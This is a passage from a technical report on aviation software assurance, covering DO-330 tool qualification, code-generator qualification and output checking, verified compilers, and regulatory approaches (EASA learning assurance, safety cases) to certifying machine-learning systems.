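One conflict concerns the Tool Qualification Plan, which describes how a team will qualify a tool. The section that defines the plan calls for it only at TQL-1 to TQL-4, and so does table T-1. Table T-10 nevertheless lists the plan as an output at every level. A note there allows a TQL-5 team to put the information in the project's Plan for Software Aspects of Certification instead, but DO-330 never specifies what that information is. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020) concludes that a TQL-5 tool needs no separate plan if the project's plan contains at least four things:

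- an overview of the tool's functions and interfaces
- the qualification evidence that the team will produce
- any special considerations, such as reuse, service history or the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic
- who is responsible for what

The same conflict affects two documents from the end of the process, the Tool Accomplishment Summary and the Tool Configuration Index. A TQL-5 team can put this information in the software project's corresponding documents too.

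Section 8 of DO-330 raises a related problem. At every tool qualification level, quality assurance staff must obtain assurance that the work complied with "approved tool plans and standards", but at TQL-5 a team does not have to write any. The Forum's *FTP1008 Inconsistency between Tool Qualification Assurance objectives and Tool Planning process objectives* (2018) resolves this by reading "tool plans" as including whatever the project's own plan contains about the tool. The staff then check that the team followed that material when it wrote the operational requirements and tested the tool.

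Neither conflict changes what a team must show about the tool itself. Both seem to have arisen because the document was written for TQL-1 and objectives were then removed for the lower levels, leaving a few references to the removed material. The Forum has no authority to change the text, and a company that follows the Forum's advice still needs its own certification authority to agree.

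## Qualifying a code generator, or checking its output instead

Pothon calls the code generator the main and perhaps the only example of a tool that can put an error into airborne software, if programs that produce configuration files also count as generators. A team that uses a generator on level A software can either qualify it at TQL-1 and trust the code, or leave it unqualified and verify everything it produces. In DO-330's appendix of frequently asked questions, FAQ D.8 covers qualified generators and FAQ D.7 covers using a qualified tool to check an unqualified one. Neither FAQ adds requirements to the standard.

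### From a control law to source code

In an invented example, engineers design a control law for how fast an airliner's nose rises or falls. The flight computer subtracts the measured pitch rate from the rate the pilot has asked for and multiplies the difference by a fixed number, the gain. It adds a correction that builds up over time, then limits the result to what the elevators can do. The engineers draw this law as a block diagram, which serves as the low-level requirements. A generator turns the diagram into C code.

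The generator's requirements must define the code for every block that the modelling language allows. For the limiter, the rule might be that the output is the upper limit if the input is above it, the lower limit if the input is below it, and otherwise the input itself. This rule mishandles "not a number", a special value in computer arithmetic that results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every greater-than or less-than comparison with this value is false, so the limiter would pass it on toward the elevators. The requirements have to specify what happens instead, or forbid models in which the value can arise.

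A diagram also doesn't show what order to calculate its blocks in. The correction that builds up over time depends on its own value from the previous cycle, so the code must read that value before overwriting it. If the generator reversed these steps, the code would still compile and run, but its answers would be slightly wrong.

Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, lists the minimum content of a generator's operational requirements:

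- a translation rule for each permitted element of a model
- rules for the order of the resulting pieces of code
- the layout of the output files
- the messages that report whether a run succeeded

The developer verifies the rules and the generator separately. Reviewers check that the code a rule prescribes means the same as the block, and in doing so might notice the trouble with "not a number". Testers then give the generator sample models and check that it follows the rules. The user runs further tests in the project's environment.

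Many errors in a generator would be harmless. Pothon points out that if the generator crashes, it produces no code, and if it writes invalid C, the compiler rejects it. A wrong comment or an unused variable doesn't change the code's behaviour. The dangerous errors are those that produce valid code that differs from the model and that no later step catches. TQL-1 is so demanding because, when nobody reviews the code, fewer later steps remain to catch these errors.

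### What the team no longer has to check

Once the generator is qualified, the team can claim credit for six DO-178C objectives that would otherwise require people to review the source code. Ansys develops KCG, the code generator in its SCADE Suite modelling tool, to TQL-1. Ansys' *Methodology Handbook* sets out what customers must still do for each objective.

| Objective for the source code | Work that remains for the team |
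|---|---|
| Complies with the low-level requirements | Review the interfaces with any code from outside the model |
| Complies with the software architecture | None specific to this objective |
| Is verifiable | None specific to this objective |
| Conforms to coding standards | Check that the code stays within the limits of the vendor's compiler tests |
| Is traceable to the low-level requirements | Confirm that the generator processed every model file |
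| Is accurate and consistent | Analyse running time, memory use and numerical overflow |

The team must also check the generator's log for errors after each run. The last row needs the most work because the answers depend on the aircraft's computer. A generator can translate the pitch law correctly and still produce code that takes 25 milliseconds to run on that computer when the limit is 20.

### The three scenarios of FAQ D.8

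Besides source code review, DO-178C requires tests to show that the executable program that runs in the aircraft meets the low-level requirements under normal and abnormal conditions. The team must also show that the test procedures and results are correct and that the tests cover all those requirements. According to Pothon, the committee agreed on how far a qualified generator helps with this work only after "a difficult and extended discussion". FAQ D.8 offers three scenarios.

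In scenario 1, the team writes tests from the low-level requirements, as it would for handwritten code. For the pitch law, these tests cover the limiter, the gain and the other blocks in the diagram.

In scenario 2, the team writes tests from the requirements that the engineers used when they drew the model. One requirement might be that the aircraft must reach the commanded pitch rate within two seconds. A test of that requirement exercises many blocks at once, and the team then has to find out whether any block went untested.

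Ansys recommends a process much like scenario 2. Engineers run the same tests first on a simulation of the model and then on the real computer. A separate tool, which Ansys supplies with evidence for TQL-4, measures how much of the model the tests exercised. Under certain conditions, full coverage of the model by the strictest measure guarantees full MC/DC coverage of the generated code, so most low-level tests of that code become unnecessary. Handwritten libraries and device drivers still need low-level tests, but they change less often.

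Scenario 3 moves the low-level testing into the qualification of the tool. The team tests code generated from a representative set of models and does not repeat those tests on each version of the airborne software. Each sample model represents a class of models that the generator should handle the same way. The team must show that this work is equivalent to testing the real software against its low-level requirements, and must measure how well the tests cover the requirements in the sample models.

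Pothon describes the main idea as a choice between work the team repeats for every version of the software and work it does once, when it qualifies the tool. Scenario 3 saves the most work later, but it depends heavily on the choice of samples. Suppose the generator handles a limiter correctly on its own but wrongly inside a block that runs only in certain flight modes. If no sample model contains that combination, the tests will not reveal the error, and every later version of the software may contain it.

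### A faithful translation of the wrong model

Qualifying a code generator gives confidence that, as Pothon puts it, "What is in the model is in the code". If an engineer enters the gain in the pitch law with the wrong sign, even a perfect generator will produce code that pushes the nose down when the pilot commands it up. FAQ D.8 therefore rules out using a code generator to verify a model.

Ansys states that KCG generates no code if a model is not "correct", which can mislead readers because "correct" here means only that the model obeys the rules of the modelling language. KCG will reject a diagram in which a block has no input or two blocks each need the other's result first, but it cannot detect a wrong sign.

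Other checks have to find that mistake. In Ansys's process, reviewers compare the model with the written requirements, and testers simulate it and compare the results with those the requirements call for. The handbook also shows how measuring coverage can uncover a gap in the requirements. In one example, the tests never reset a certain block. The engineers find that the model correctly resets the block when the speed mode changes, but that the requirements leave this out. They correct the requirements, and someone can then write the missing test.

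### Checking the output of an unqualified generator

A tool does not need to be qualified if somebody verifies its output. Instead of qualifying a level A code generator at TQL-1, the team can therefore check the generator's output with a program qualified at TQL-5. MathWorks (2018), which sells the modelling tool Simulink, shows this arrangement in a poster on DO-178C workflows. FAQ D.7 lists four issues the team has to settle.

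The checker, together with any other tools and human reviewers, must cover every objective that applies to the generated code. Comparing the code with the model, for example, does not check coding standards or running time. Pothon explains that the checker's requirements have to include the generator's translation rules, reworded to detect errors. The rule "for a limiter, generate this code" becomes "report an error if the code for a limiter is not exactly this". The checker must also detect code that corresponds to nothing in the model, which is hard to specify except in general terms. Pothon thinks the checker's requirements may be harder to write than the generator's.

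The team must run the checker in the configuration for which it was qualified. If an option makes the checker skip certain files, it can report no errors even when those files contain some.

**The same mistake must not affect both the generator and the checker.** If both use a library that misreads the limits in the pitch law, the checker will pass the generator's wrong code. FAQ D.7 suggests that separate people develop the two tools, or that the tools work in different ways. The developers may work for the same company. Pothon adds that two tools written in the same programming language might not count as dissimilar, because they would share a compiler or interpreter.

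The generator must not be able to interfere with the checker or alter its results, for instance by overwriting the checker's files when both run on the same workstation.

Pothon reports that this approach has worked for generators of configuration files and databases, where engineers can define the full content of the output in advance. For code generated from a design model, a team usually needs several checking tools and some manual review.

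The team also gets less credit. It can satisfy the objectives for reviewing source code this way, but Pothon does not allow any reduction in testing, including the low-level tests, because nobody has done the work on sample models that scenario 3 requires.

Some teams ask whether they could avoid qualification by running two unqualified generators and comparing the results. Pothon says no, because an unqualified tool whose output nobody verifies earns no credit, and "n x 0 = 0 for any n". Agreement between two programs does not show that either matches the model. He admits that projects have won acceptance for pairs of unqualified tools on simple jobs such as comparing two files. The Forum for Aeronautical Software considered a paper on the question but could not reach consensus and dropped the proposal, so Pothon published his analysis as a personal view.

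### When qualification pays

Kornecki thought in 2007 that companies had no incentive to qualify a development tool, because verifying its output took much less effort and had the same result. His team looked for qualified development tools and found only a handful, mostly by word of mouth.

Which option takes less work depends on how often a team repeats the verification. Suppose, using invented figures, that qualifying a generator takes 12,000 hours more than building and qualifying a checker, and that it saves 400 hours of reviewing and testing on each version of the software. The savings then equal the extra work after 30 versions. A single project may never release that many, so a company that builds a generator for one aircraft would do better to check the output. A vendor with 15 customers reaches 30 when each has released two versions.

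KCG fits this pattern. It first appeared in 1999 and later belonged to Esterel Technologies, which Ansys has since bought. According to Esterel's announcement in Electronic Specifier, *Esterel Technologies Expands Certification Coverage with SCADE*, American, Canadian and European authorities had accepted KCG by about 2008 as a qualified tool for level A software on more than 25 aircraft programmes. This is a vendor's count, but it does not contradict Kornecki, since qualified tools can be rare even when one of them serves many programmes.

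KCG also got around an obstacle Kornecki had described, vendors' reluctance to disclose how their tools work. Ansys gives customers the documents they need to make their case, including the operational requirements, the definition of the modelling language and a list of unresolved defects. It keeps the design, source code and test cases on its own premises, where certification authorities can audit them.

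The work also had to begin early. Esterel decided in 2006 to write a new version of the generator in Objective Caml, a functional programming language. *Experience Report* describes the difficulty of doing so under DO-178B and the equivalent standards in other industries.

A large company can also qualify a generator for its own use. Aviation Today's *Thales Develops, Verifies Autocode Generator Using AdaCore Tool* (2017) reports that the French avionics maker Thales qualified one at TQL-2 for level B software. Thales had built the tool itself, so it already had all the evidence about the tool's development.

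### Compilers, proofs and translation validation

The generated C code still has to pass through a compiler, which most projects do not qualify. Kornecki recommended that generators use only a few simple language constructs and that teams test the compiler on them, with the same compiler settings as for the real software. Ansys sells a kit for these tests. Customers compile its samples of the kinds of code KCG produces and run them on their own aircraft computer.

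Ordinary compilers make mistakes. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen, Eide and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random but valid C programs. The researchers compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in the compiled programs' output. They reported hundreds of previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning.

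One of those compilers was CompCert, which Leroy (2009) describes in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. Its developers wrote a mathematical proof that the compiled program behaves as the source program prescribes, and a computer checked every step of the proof. Yang and colleagues found a few errors in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, such as the front end that first processed the source code. In the proved parts, they found none of the optimization errors they had found in other compilers. Random testing cannot rule out such errors, but this was a hard test, and the result suggests that the proof worked where it applied. The errors in the unproved parts show why a user of a proved tool needs to know exactly what the proof covers.

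*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software* (Bedin França et al., 2012) evaluated CompCert on generated Airbus flight-control code. Developers of such software often turn off a compiler's optimizations so that each piece of source code yields a predictable pattern of machine code that people can check, but this makes the program slower. With CompCert, the team could rely on the proof and let the compiler optimize. The compiled program was smaller and had a shorter worst-case running time than the one produced by the existing, unoptimized process. The study evaluated the compiler's suitability and did not by itself lead to any authority's approval.

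Proving a whole compiler correct takes years, and developers must extend the proof whenever they change the compiler. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman (1998) proposed an alternative in *Translation Validation*. After each run of the compiler, a separate validator program tries to prove that the output has the same meaning as the input. If it succeeds, the user can rely on that output without trusting the compiler. If it fails, an engineer has to investigate, because the compiler may have made a mistake or the validator may have missed a proof that exists. Pnueli and his colleagues developed the method for checking translations into C from a language in the same family as SCADE's.

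A checker of the kind Pothon describes would compare the code for the pitch law's limiter with a prescribed pattern and reject any other code, even if it worked. A validator would accept different code if it could prove that the output was the same for every possible input, which leaves the compiler free to optimize.

Developers can either establish trust in a compiler once, by proving it correct, or check each translation with a validator. This choice resembles the one between FAQ D.8 and FAQ D.7. CompCert combines the two approaches for one difficult step, assigning variables to the processor's registers. It uses an unproved algorithm and checks each result with a validator that its developers have proved correct.

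### How other industries grade tools

ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 61508 for industrial electronics and EN 50128 for railways have their own rules for software tools. In all three, a higher number means a more demanding grade, which is the opposite of DO-330.

| Standard | What determines the grade | Grades | Grade of KCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | Whether a tool error could cause or miss a fault in the product, and how likely other steps are to prevent or detect the error | TCL 1 (no qualification needed) to TCL 3 | TCL 3 |
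| IEC 61508 (general industry) | What the tool's output is used for | T1: cannot affect the program; T2: could miss an error; T3: contributes to the program | T3 |
| EN 50128 (railways) | As in IEC 61508 | T1 to T3, as in IEC 61508 | T3 |

The T classes depend on the kind of tool, as DO-178B's old division between development and verification tools did, and not on which other checks a team drops. The car standard takes those checks into account, so an unqualified generator whose errors a good checker would almost certainly catch can be rated TCL 1, which has much the same effect as the route in FAQ D.7. Unlike DO-178C, none of the three standards bases a tool's grade on how critical the software is, although criticality affects the evidence they require.

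Ansys (2013) counted ten safety authorities in five industries that had accepted SCADE's generators. DO-330 was written in the hope that several industries would adopt a single qualification process, which would spare vendors from repeating the work for each industry. But Ansys still supplies evidence for separate KCG ratings under DO-330, IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and EN 50716, the successor to EN 50128.

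Outside aviation, a vendor can also obtain a certificate for the tool itself. TÜV, a German testing organization, certified KCG 6.6 as suitable for developing safety-related software under the industrial, railway and car standards. The certificate is not tied to a particular machine, train or car. An aircraft manufacturer that buys the same generator still has to justify its use on each project.

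## The view that new process objectives can cover machine learning

People give four main answers to whether aviation's methods carry over to machine learning and AI agents, and many accept more than one. Some would keep the present system of graded objectives and write new ones for software that learns from data. Others would have the developer present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Advocates of run-time assurance would treat the AI as untrusted and use a simple, trusted monitor to override it when it nears a limit. The most sceptical argue that general-purpose agents fall outside these standards because nobody can list in advance what users will ask of them.

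The view that new process objectives can cover machine learning is the closest to official policy. EASA, the FAA, and a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, all work from it. The committee, which SAE calls G-34 and EUROCAE calls WG-114, dates from 2019.

Proponents of this view first argue that much of the existing method still works. FAA regulations require any system, including a neural network, to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. An analyst can grade the severity of a windshear predictor's failures without knowing whether a programmer wrote the prediction rules or an algorithm learned them. The first principle in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is to use existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate.

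DO-178C also offers a precedent, because its supplements address new techniques. EASA's Concept Paper of March 2024 similarly keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and changes the methods only for the layers of design that rely on learning. A company that knows DO-178C would already know much of what EASA expects.

### What the existing objectives miss

Suppose a company builds a traffic detector that uses a neural network to examine images from an aircraft's camera and alert the pilot to other aircraft nearby. Companies are already developing such systems. The developers collect images in which people have marked the aircraft, and a training algorithm adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's outputs match the marks. The developers don't write low-level requirements for what a distant glider looks like.

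The program that runs the network can be short, and a reviewer can trace each line to a requirement to multiply, add or compare numbers. But the network's ability to recognise a glider lies in its weights. Running the program on a handful of images might execute all of it, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing about that ability from full structural coverage.

The joint committee reviewed the existing standards in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a "statement of concerns". According to its later slides for an FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the problem is that people cannot directly understand the design of a trained model or directly trace its low-level design to the functions the aircraft needs. The FAA adds that conventional assurance assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of a design.

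EASA's proposed remedy is "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to cover errors in the learning process. The developer must also show that the model generalises well enough and is robust enough. DO-178C already requires tests of a program's robustness to abnormal inputs, so only the generalisation requirement is new.

EASA's aim has become more modest since it introduced the idea. Aviation Today (2021) quoted an EASA paper in which the main challenge was "providing guarantees" that a model would perform adequately on previously unseen operational data. By 2024 EASA was asking for "an adequate level of confidence".

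### Training and verification, step by step

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design down the left side and verification up the right. EASA's version for machine learning is a W, because the team verifies the model after training and again after preparing it for the aircraft's computer. For the traffic detector, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The team defines the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the model has to work. For the detector, these might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, altitudes below 3,000 metres and certain kinds of aircraft. EASA distinguishes this from the operational domain of the whole system, which may be wider if other equipment takes over at night. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, works through a collision-avoidance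 example. The method starts from how people will use the system, divides the system into functions, and derives the model's domain from the result.
2. The team derives data requirements from that domain. They specify how many images it needs of each kind of aircraft, background and light, and how accurate the marks must be. The team divides the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set that it keeps out of training.
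3. The developers choose the network's structure and the training algorithm, record the settings and train the model.
4. They verify the trained model on the test set. They measure its performance against the requirements, study its errors, and look for evidence of generalisation and robustness.
5. They implement the model on the target hardware. To make the network fast enough, they may convert its weights from 32-bit numbers to 8-bit ones, and the rounding can change some answers. EASA calls the result the "inference model".
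6. They verify the inference model on that hardware and integrate it with the rest of the system. The process also includes an independent check of the data and the learning.

EASA introduced a new unit, the "AI/ML constituent", to mark where this process applies. It contains the model and the conventional software that prepares the model's inputs and handles its outputs. The usual system process still applies above the constituent, and conventional software elsewhere in the aircraft still follows DO-178C.

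The process also assumes that the weights do not change once the system is in service, so the aircraft flies with the same weights that the testers examined. The FAA separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation, and wants a distinct method of assurance for each. The committee's first standard excludes learning AI.

### What MLEAP found about the evidence

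EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval, to find out how applicants could meet the hardest objectives. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues summarised the project in *MLEAP* in May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis studied three applications. The first transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, with a target word error rate of 10%, and the second detects damage in images of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. The third is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, for which a neural network has to reproduce the contents of large lookup tables.

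A data set is complete if it covers the whole operational design domain, and representative if its mix of cases matches real operations. These two aims can conflict. If one aircraft in a thousand is a white glider against cloud, a representative set of 10,000 aircraft images contains about ten, probably too few to learn from. EASA expects applicants to show how they collected, selected and labelled the data, and to justify its quality and representativeness.

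Galibert and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of data, and drew on over 80 references for ways to assess them. No method they tested could isolate even a few of those factors. Experts had to interpret the results carefully, and the methods produced nothing useful for the speech data. They recommend combining methods, using the operational design domain to specify the data beforehand and the trained model's errors to find what is missing. A team can do this, but an expert still has to judge whether the data are good enough.

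**Generalisation.** A model generalises if it performs about as well on new data from its domain as on the data used to train it. A network can fail at this by memorising its training images. EASA's Concept Paper includes an objective about generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse the model can do on new data. One of the simplest is

true error ≤ training error + √((ln *H* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

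where *n* is the number of training examples, *H* is the number of different models that training could have produced, and *δ* is the chance that the bound is wrong. The formula assumes that the examples are independent samples of the conditions the model will meet in service.

A tiny network with 100 weights of 8 bits each has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible versions. If it is trained on a million independent images, then with 99% confidence its true error is at most 1.7 percentage points above its training error. For a network with 10 million such weights, the same formula gives a margin of 527 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. A million video frames from a few flights would also not be independent, because successive frames look nearly alike.

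Researchers have developed much better bounds than this one, but the difficulty with large networks remains. In the aviation applications, Galibert and colleagues obtained precise bounds for moderately sized networks and inconclusive ones for deep neural networks. They also warn that some common measures get worse as generalisation improves. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation, error analysis and conformal prediction, which gives each output a range of possible answers and a stated chance that the range includes the right one.

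A robust model keeps performing when its inputs are unusual or disturbed, for example by glare, a dirty lens or deliberate changes meant to deceive it. EASA treats performance under small variations in normal inputs as a separate property, stability. To assess robustness, teams can run the model on many disturbed images and count the errors, try the system in the field, or use formal methods to prove that certain disturbances cannot change the output.

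Galibert and colleagues found that most properties a team can verify are local. A solver might prove that a detector still finds the aircraft in one photograph if the brightness of every pixel changes by up to 1%, but the proof does not apply to other photographs. Verification over a whole domain is possible only in some cases where the model has few inputs, and a camera image has millions. The researchers still consider EASA's robustness requirements applicable in practice, provided that teams combine methods.

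### AI levels and software levels

EASA also classifies applications by how much authority people give the AI. The 2024 Concept Paper has levels 1 to 3, and a paper EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September also includes a level 0.

| AI level | What the AI does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | No direct contact with the AI |
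| 1A | Adds to what the person perceives or understands | Takes every decision and every action |
| 1B | Helps the person choose a decision or action | Takes every decision and every action |
| 2A | Cooperates, and can select and carry out actions | Oversees fully and can override |
| 2B | Collaborates toward a shared goal | Oversees fully and can override |
| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
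| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | None during operation |

The traffic detector would be level 1, since it only alerts the pilot. These levels are separate from software levels A to E, which depend on the harm a failure could do. A system that only gives advice can still contribute to a crash if the pilot follows bad advice. EASA therefore uses both scales to decide which objectives apply.

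In 2024 EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning, in which the training data include the right answers, only in software of level C or lower. It would accept unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without such answers, only at level D or lower. EASA said there was too little experience in service, and no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at the higher levels. The joint committee's draft sets the same level C limit for aircraft, but for ground systems such as air traffic control it allows one level higher than EASA would accept.

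### Rules and standards still in draft

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, it covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that learn from data. It addresses systems that assist people (level 1) or work with them (level 2).

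The proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to write it into the rules for each area of aviation. In *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, Ryan (2026) reported in September that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. The slides *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, by Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, show this phase running until 2027.

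Meanwhile, EASA extended its technical guidance on 3 June 2026 by releasing Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, which was open for comment until 12 August. EASA (2026) describes it as the last issue planned in its current roadmap. It adds level 3, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards). A reinforcement learning model trains in an environment, usually a simulator, rather than on a fixed set of labelled examples. Evidence about the simulator and the situations it generates then has to replace evidence about data.

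*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters, describes two more ideas from the paper. EASA treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability, so an engineer who cannot trace an output to a requirement can at least show that it occurred under the declared conditions. EASA also proposes some credit for a "net safety benefit". If an AI system clearly makes operations safer overall, the applicant may lower its assurance level by one step, but never for the most catastrophic failures. This would change the present method, which counts only the harm a system could do when it fails.

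Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants human operators to remain the only decision-makers. The association also cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, which Level 3 would do.

As of October 2026, the joint committee has not published its standard, which is numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) presented the life cycle at the core of the standard. It also compared existing standards and guidelines from several industries with the committee's list of objectives, and only three covered more than half of the list. The committee's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee aimed to hold a second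 ballot in March 2026 and publish in June. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Reports on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

The delay matters in the United States too, because one of the principles in the FAA's roadmap is to use industry consensus standards. The FAA wrote in 2024 that industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI. Its approach is to start with applications where a failure would do little harm and extend the methods with experience. Unmanned Airspace reported that the agency also planned a policy statement telling applicants to disclose their use of AI early and discuss a path to certification. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of an American research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still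 calls for AI-specific standards and "significant advancements" in assurance.

EASA describes level 2 as "human-AI teaming", while the FAA insists that AI is a tool and cannot be a copilot or a member of the crew. The FAA is concerned that treating software as a colleague makes it unclear who is responsible for it, and may lead pilots to expect it to fail as a person would. The two authorities differ less in practice than in language, since EASA also holds the human user accountable at level 2.

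### Learned systems close to approval

Applicants do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA can impose special conditions on a particular product when the ordinary requirements do not cover a new technology. EASA says certification projects already use its concept papers in this way.

The system closest to approval appears to be similar to the invented one above. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports a forecast by Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, that an AI-based traffic detection system could be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. EASA's paper of September 2026 names no certified product and describes AI assistance for flight crews as something the industry is exploring.

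The FAA cites one earlier use of machine learning, in ACAS X, the newer family of collision-avoidance systems. Developers used it to produce weighted risk models that replaced logic designed around particular scenarios. This precedent is limited, because ACAS X uses a fixed lookup table, which is far easier to examine than a network that interprets camera images.

### Can objectives show that a model is safe?

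The main objection to this view is that a team could satisfy every objective and still install a model that behaves dangerously. Defining the domain carefully, documenting the data, testing the model twice and keeping perfect records would not prove that the detector will see the next glider. The same doubt applies to DO-178C, whose effect on safety is also hard to measure, but a reviewer of conventional code can at least read the logic and consider what it would do in a new situation.

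In its August 2025 slides, the joint committee responded with what it called an incremental and cautious approach. Engineers must still do the usual safety assessment, and they may not use the standard if the result calls for software above level C. The model cannot learn in service. System requirements determine the performance and data quality the model needs, and the work must be more rigorous when a failure could do more harm.

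Most of that reply is about limiting the damage a bad model could do, which is a sensible start but does not show that a model is good. The part about the model's behaviour is the committee's statement that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". By that definition, whether a model counts as safe depends on which thresholds the team chooses.

Suppose the detector must find the aircraft in 95% of images. If its misses occur independently, the chance of missing the same aircraft in three images in a row is 1 in 8,000, and the pilot gets a warning almost at once. If it instead misses every white glider against cloud and nothing else, it can still score 95%, but the pilot never gets a warning about those gliders. Galibert and colleagues raise this problem when they ask what 95% accuracy means and how the 5% of errors are distributed.

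The team could set a separate threshold for gliders against cloud, and a good operational design domain would prompt it to do so, but this works only for categories somebody thought of. EASA allows for the others in a separate part of its framework, safety risk mitigation, which assumes that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet all the objectives. In those cases, EASA expects the applicant to deal with the remaining risk by other means.

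## The view that approval should rest on an explicit safety argument

A team that meets a 95% threshold does not have to write down why missing one image in twenty is acceptable. DO-178C similarly lists the evidence a developer must produce but hardly explains why that evidence is enough. John Rushby of the American research institute SRI, Robin Bloomfield of the British safety consultancy Adelard and Michael Holloway of NASA want developers to argue in a safety case that their evidence is enough. The authority would then base its approval on whether the argument holds.

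Supporters of this view worry most about changes in technology. In workshop slides, Rushby (2016) wrote that "we don't really know why DO-178B worked", which makes it hard to predict how well the same methods will work on unmanned aircraft or more autonomous systems. Revising the standard for each new technique would be slow, since by his count DO-178C took a decade. Railways, nuclear plants and makers of infusion pumps already used safety cases, and he suggested that aviation consider them too.

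Structural coverage illustrates the problem. For the spoiler software, it helps show that the tests were thorough and that the program contains no code beyond what its requirements call for, but for a neural network it is almost no evidence of either. An explicit argument would list coverage as evidence for those two claims, so a reviewer could immediately see that both need other evidence when the software is a neural network.

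### The parts of a safety case

A safety case uses an argument to connect evidence to a claim. It states the argument's assumptions, and a careful one also records defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. The table presents the earlier traffic detector calculation as a small safety case, using invented figures.

| Part | In the detector's case |
|---|---|
| Claim | When another aircraft is on a collision course, the detector warns the pilot in time in at least 999 encounters out of 1,000. |
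| Evidence | The model missed the aircraft in 5% of test images. Flight trials show that the camera takes three images before the pilot has to act. |
| Argument | The warning fails only if the model misses all three images. The chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. |
| Assumptions | The test images resemble those in service. A miss in one image does not make a miss in the next more likely. |
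| Defeater | Some aircraft, such as white gliders against cloud, may be hard to see in every image. |

The assumption about misses is now written down, so a reviewer who knows something about gliders can challenge it. The team would then have to test the model on sequences of images. Suppose the model misses one aircraft in 200 in all three images. The detector then fails five times as often as the claim allows, and 40 times as often as the calculation predicted. The team might retrain the model, add a receiver for the position signals that many gliders transmit, or make a weaker claim.

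Philosophers would call that test result a rebutting defeater, because it shows the claim is false. An undercutting defeater shows only that the evidence doesn't support the claim. For example, if all the test images came from one airfield, the detector might still work well elsewhere, but the team would have no grounds for saying so.

Finding defeaters depends a good deal on experience and imagination. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, say that the search has no structure, and sort defeaters into seven broad categories that teams can reuse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each defeater, with the reason for raising it, the assumptions behind it and the damage it could do to the argument. The record is most useful when a team dismisses a defeater, because a reviewer can check whether the team had a good reason.

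### The argument behind DO-178C

Holloway thought that DO-178C contained an argument that nobody had written down. He reported early progress on recovering it in *Making the Implicit Explicit*, and he and Patrick Graydon published the full reconstruction in *Explicate '78*. They used Goal Structuring Notation, which diagrams an argument with arrows connecting claims to the reasoning and evidence that support them. DO-248C gives a rationale for the objectives, but a good reason for each objective doesn't show that all of them together are enough.

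In outline, the implicit argument goes like this:

1. The system engineers have put everything that safety demands of the software into the requirements they hand over.
2. Each later layer, from high-level requirements to code, faithfully carries out the layer above it.
3. The finished program does what the requirements call for, and contains nothing else that matters.
4. The team planned its work, controlled its files and followed its plans, so the records behind the other steps are trustworthy.

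Only step 1 of the argument concerns safety, and Holloway and Graydon trace that step to the separate safety process. The rest of the argument concerns correctness. The software level affects how much of the argument the developer has to support, and at level D that excludes most of step 2.

For the traffic detector, steps 1 and 4 carry over with few changes. Step 2 fails at the network's weights, and step 3 becomes much harder to support because the team can test only a tiny sample of the images the camera might produce. Engineers can therefore say which claims need new evidence, the benefit Rushby hoped for. But a reconstruction can only bring out what the committee's reasoning must have been, and cannot show that it is sound.

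### Intent, correctness and innocuity

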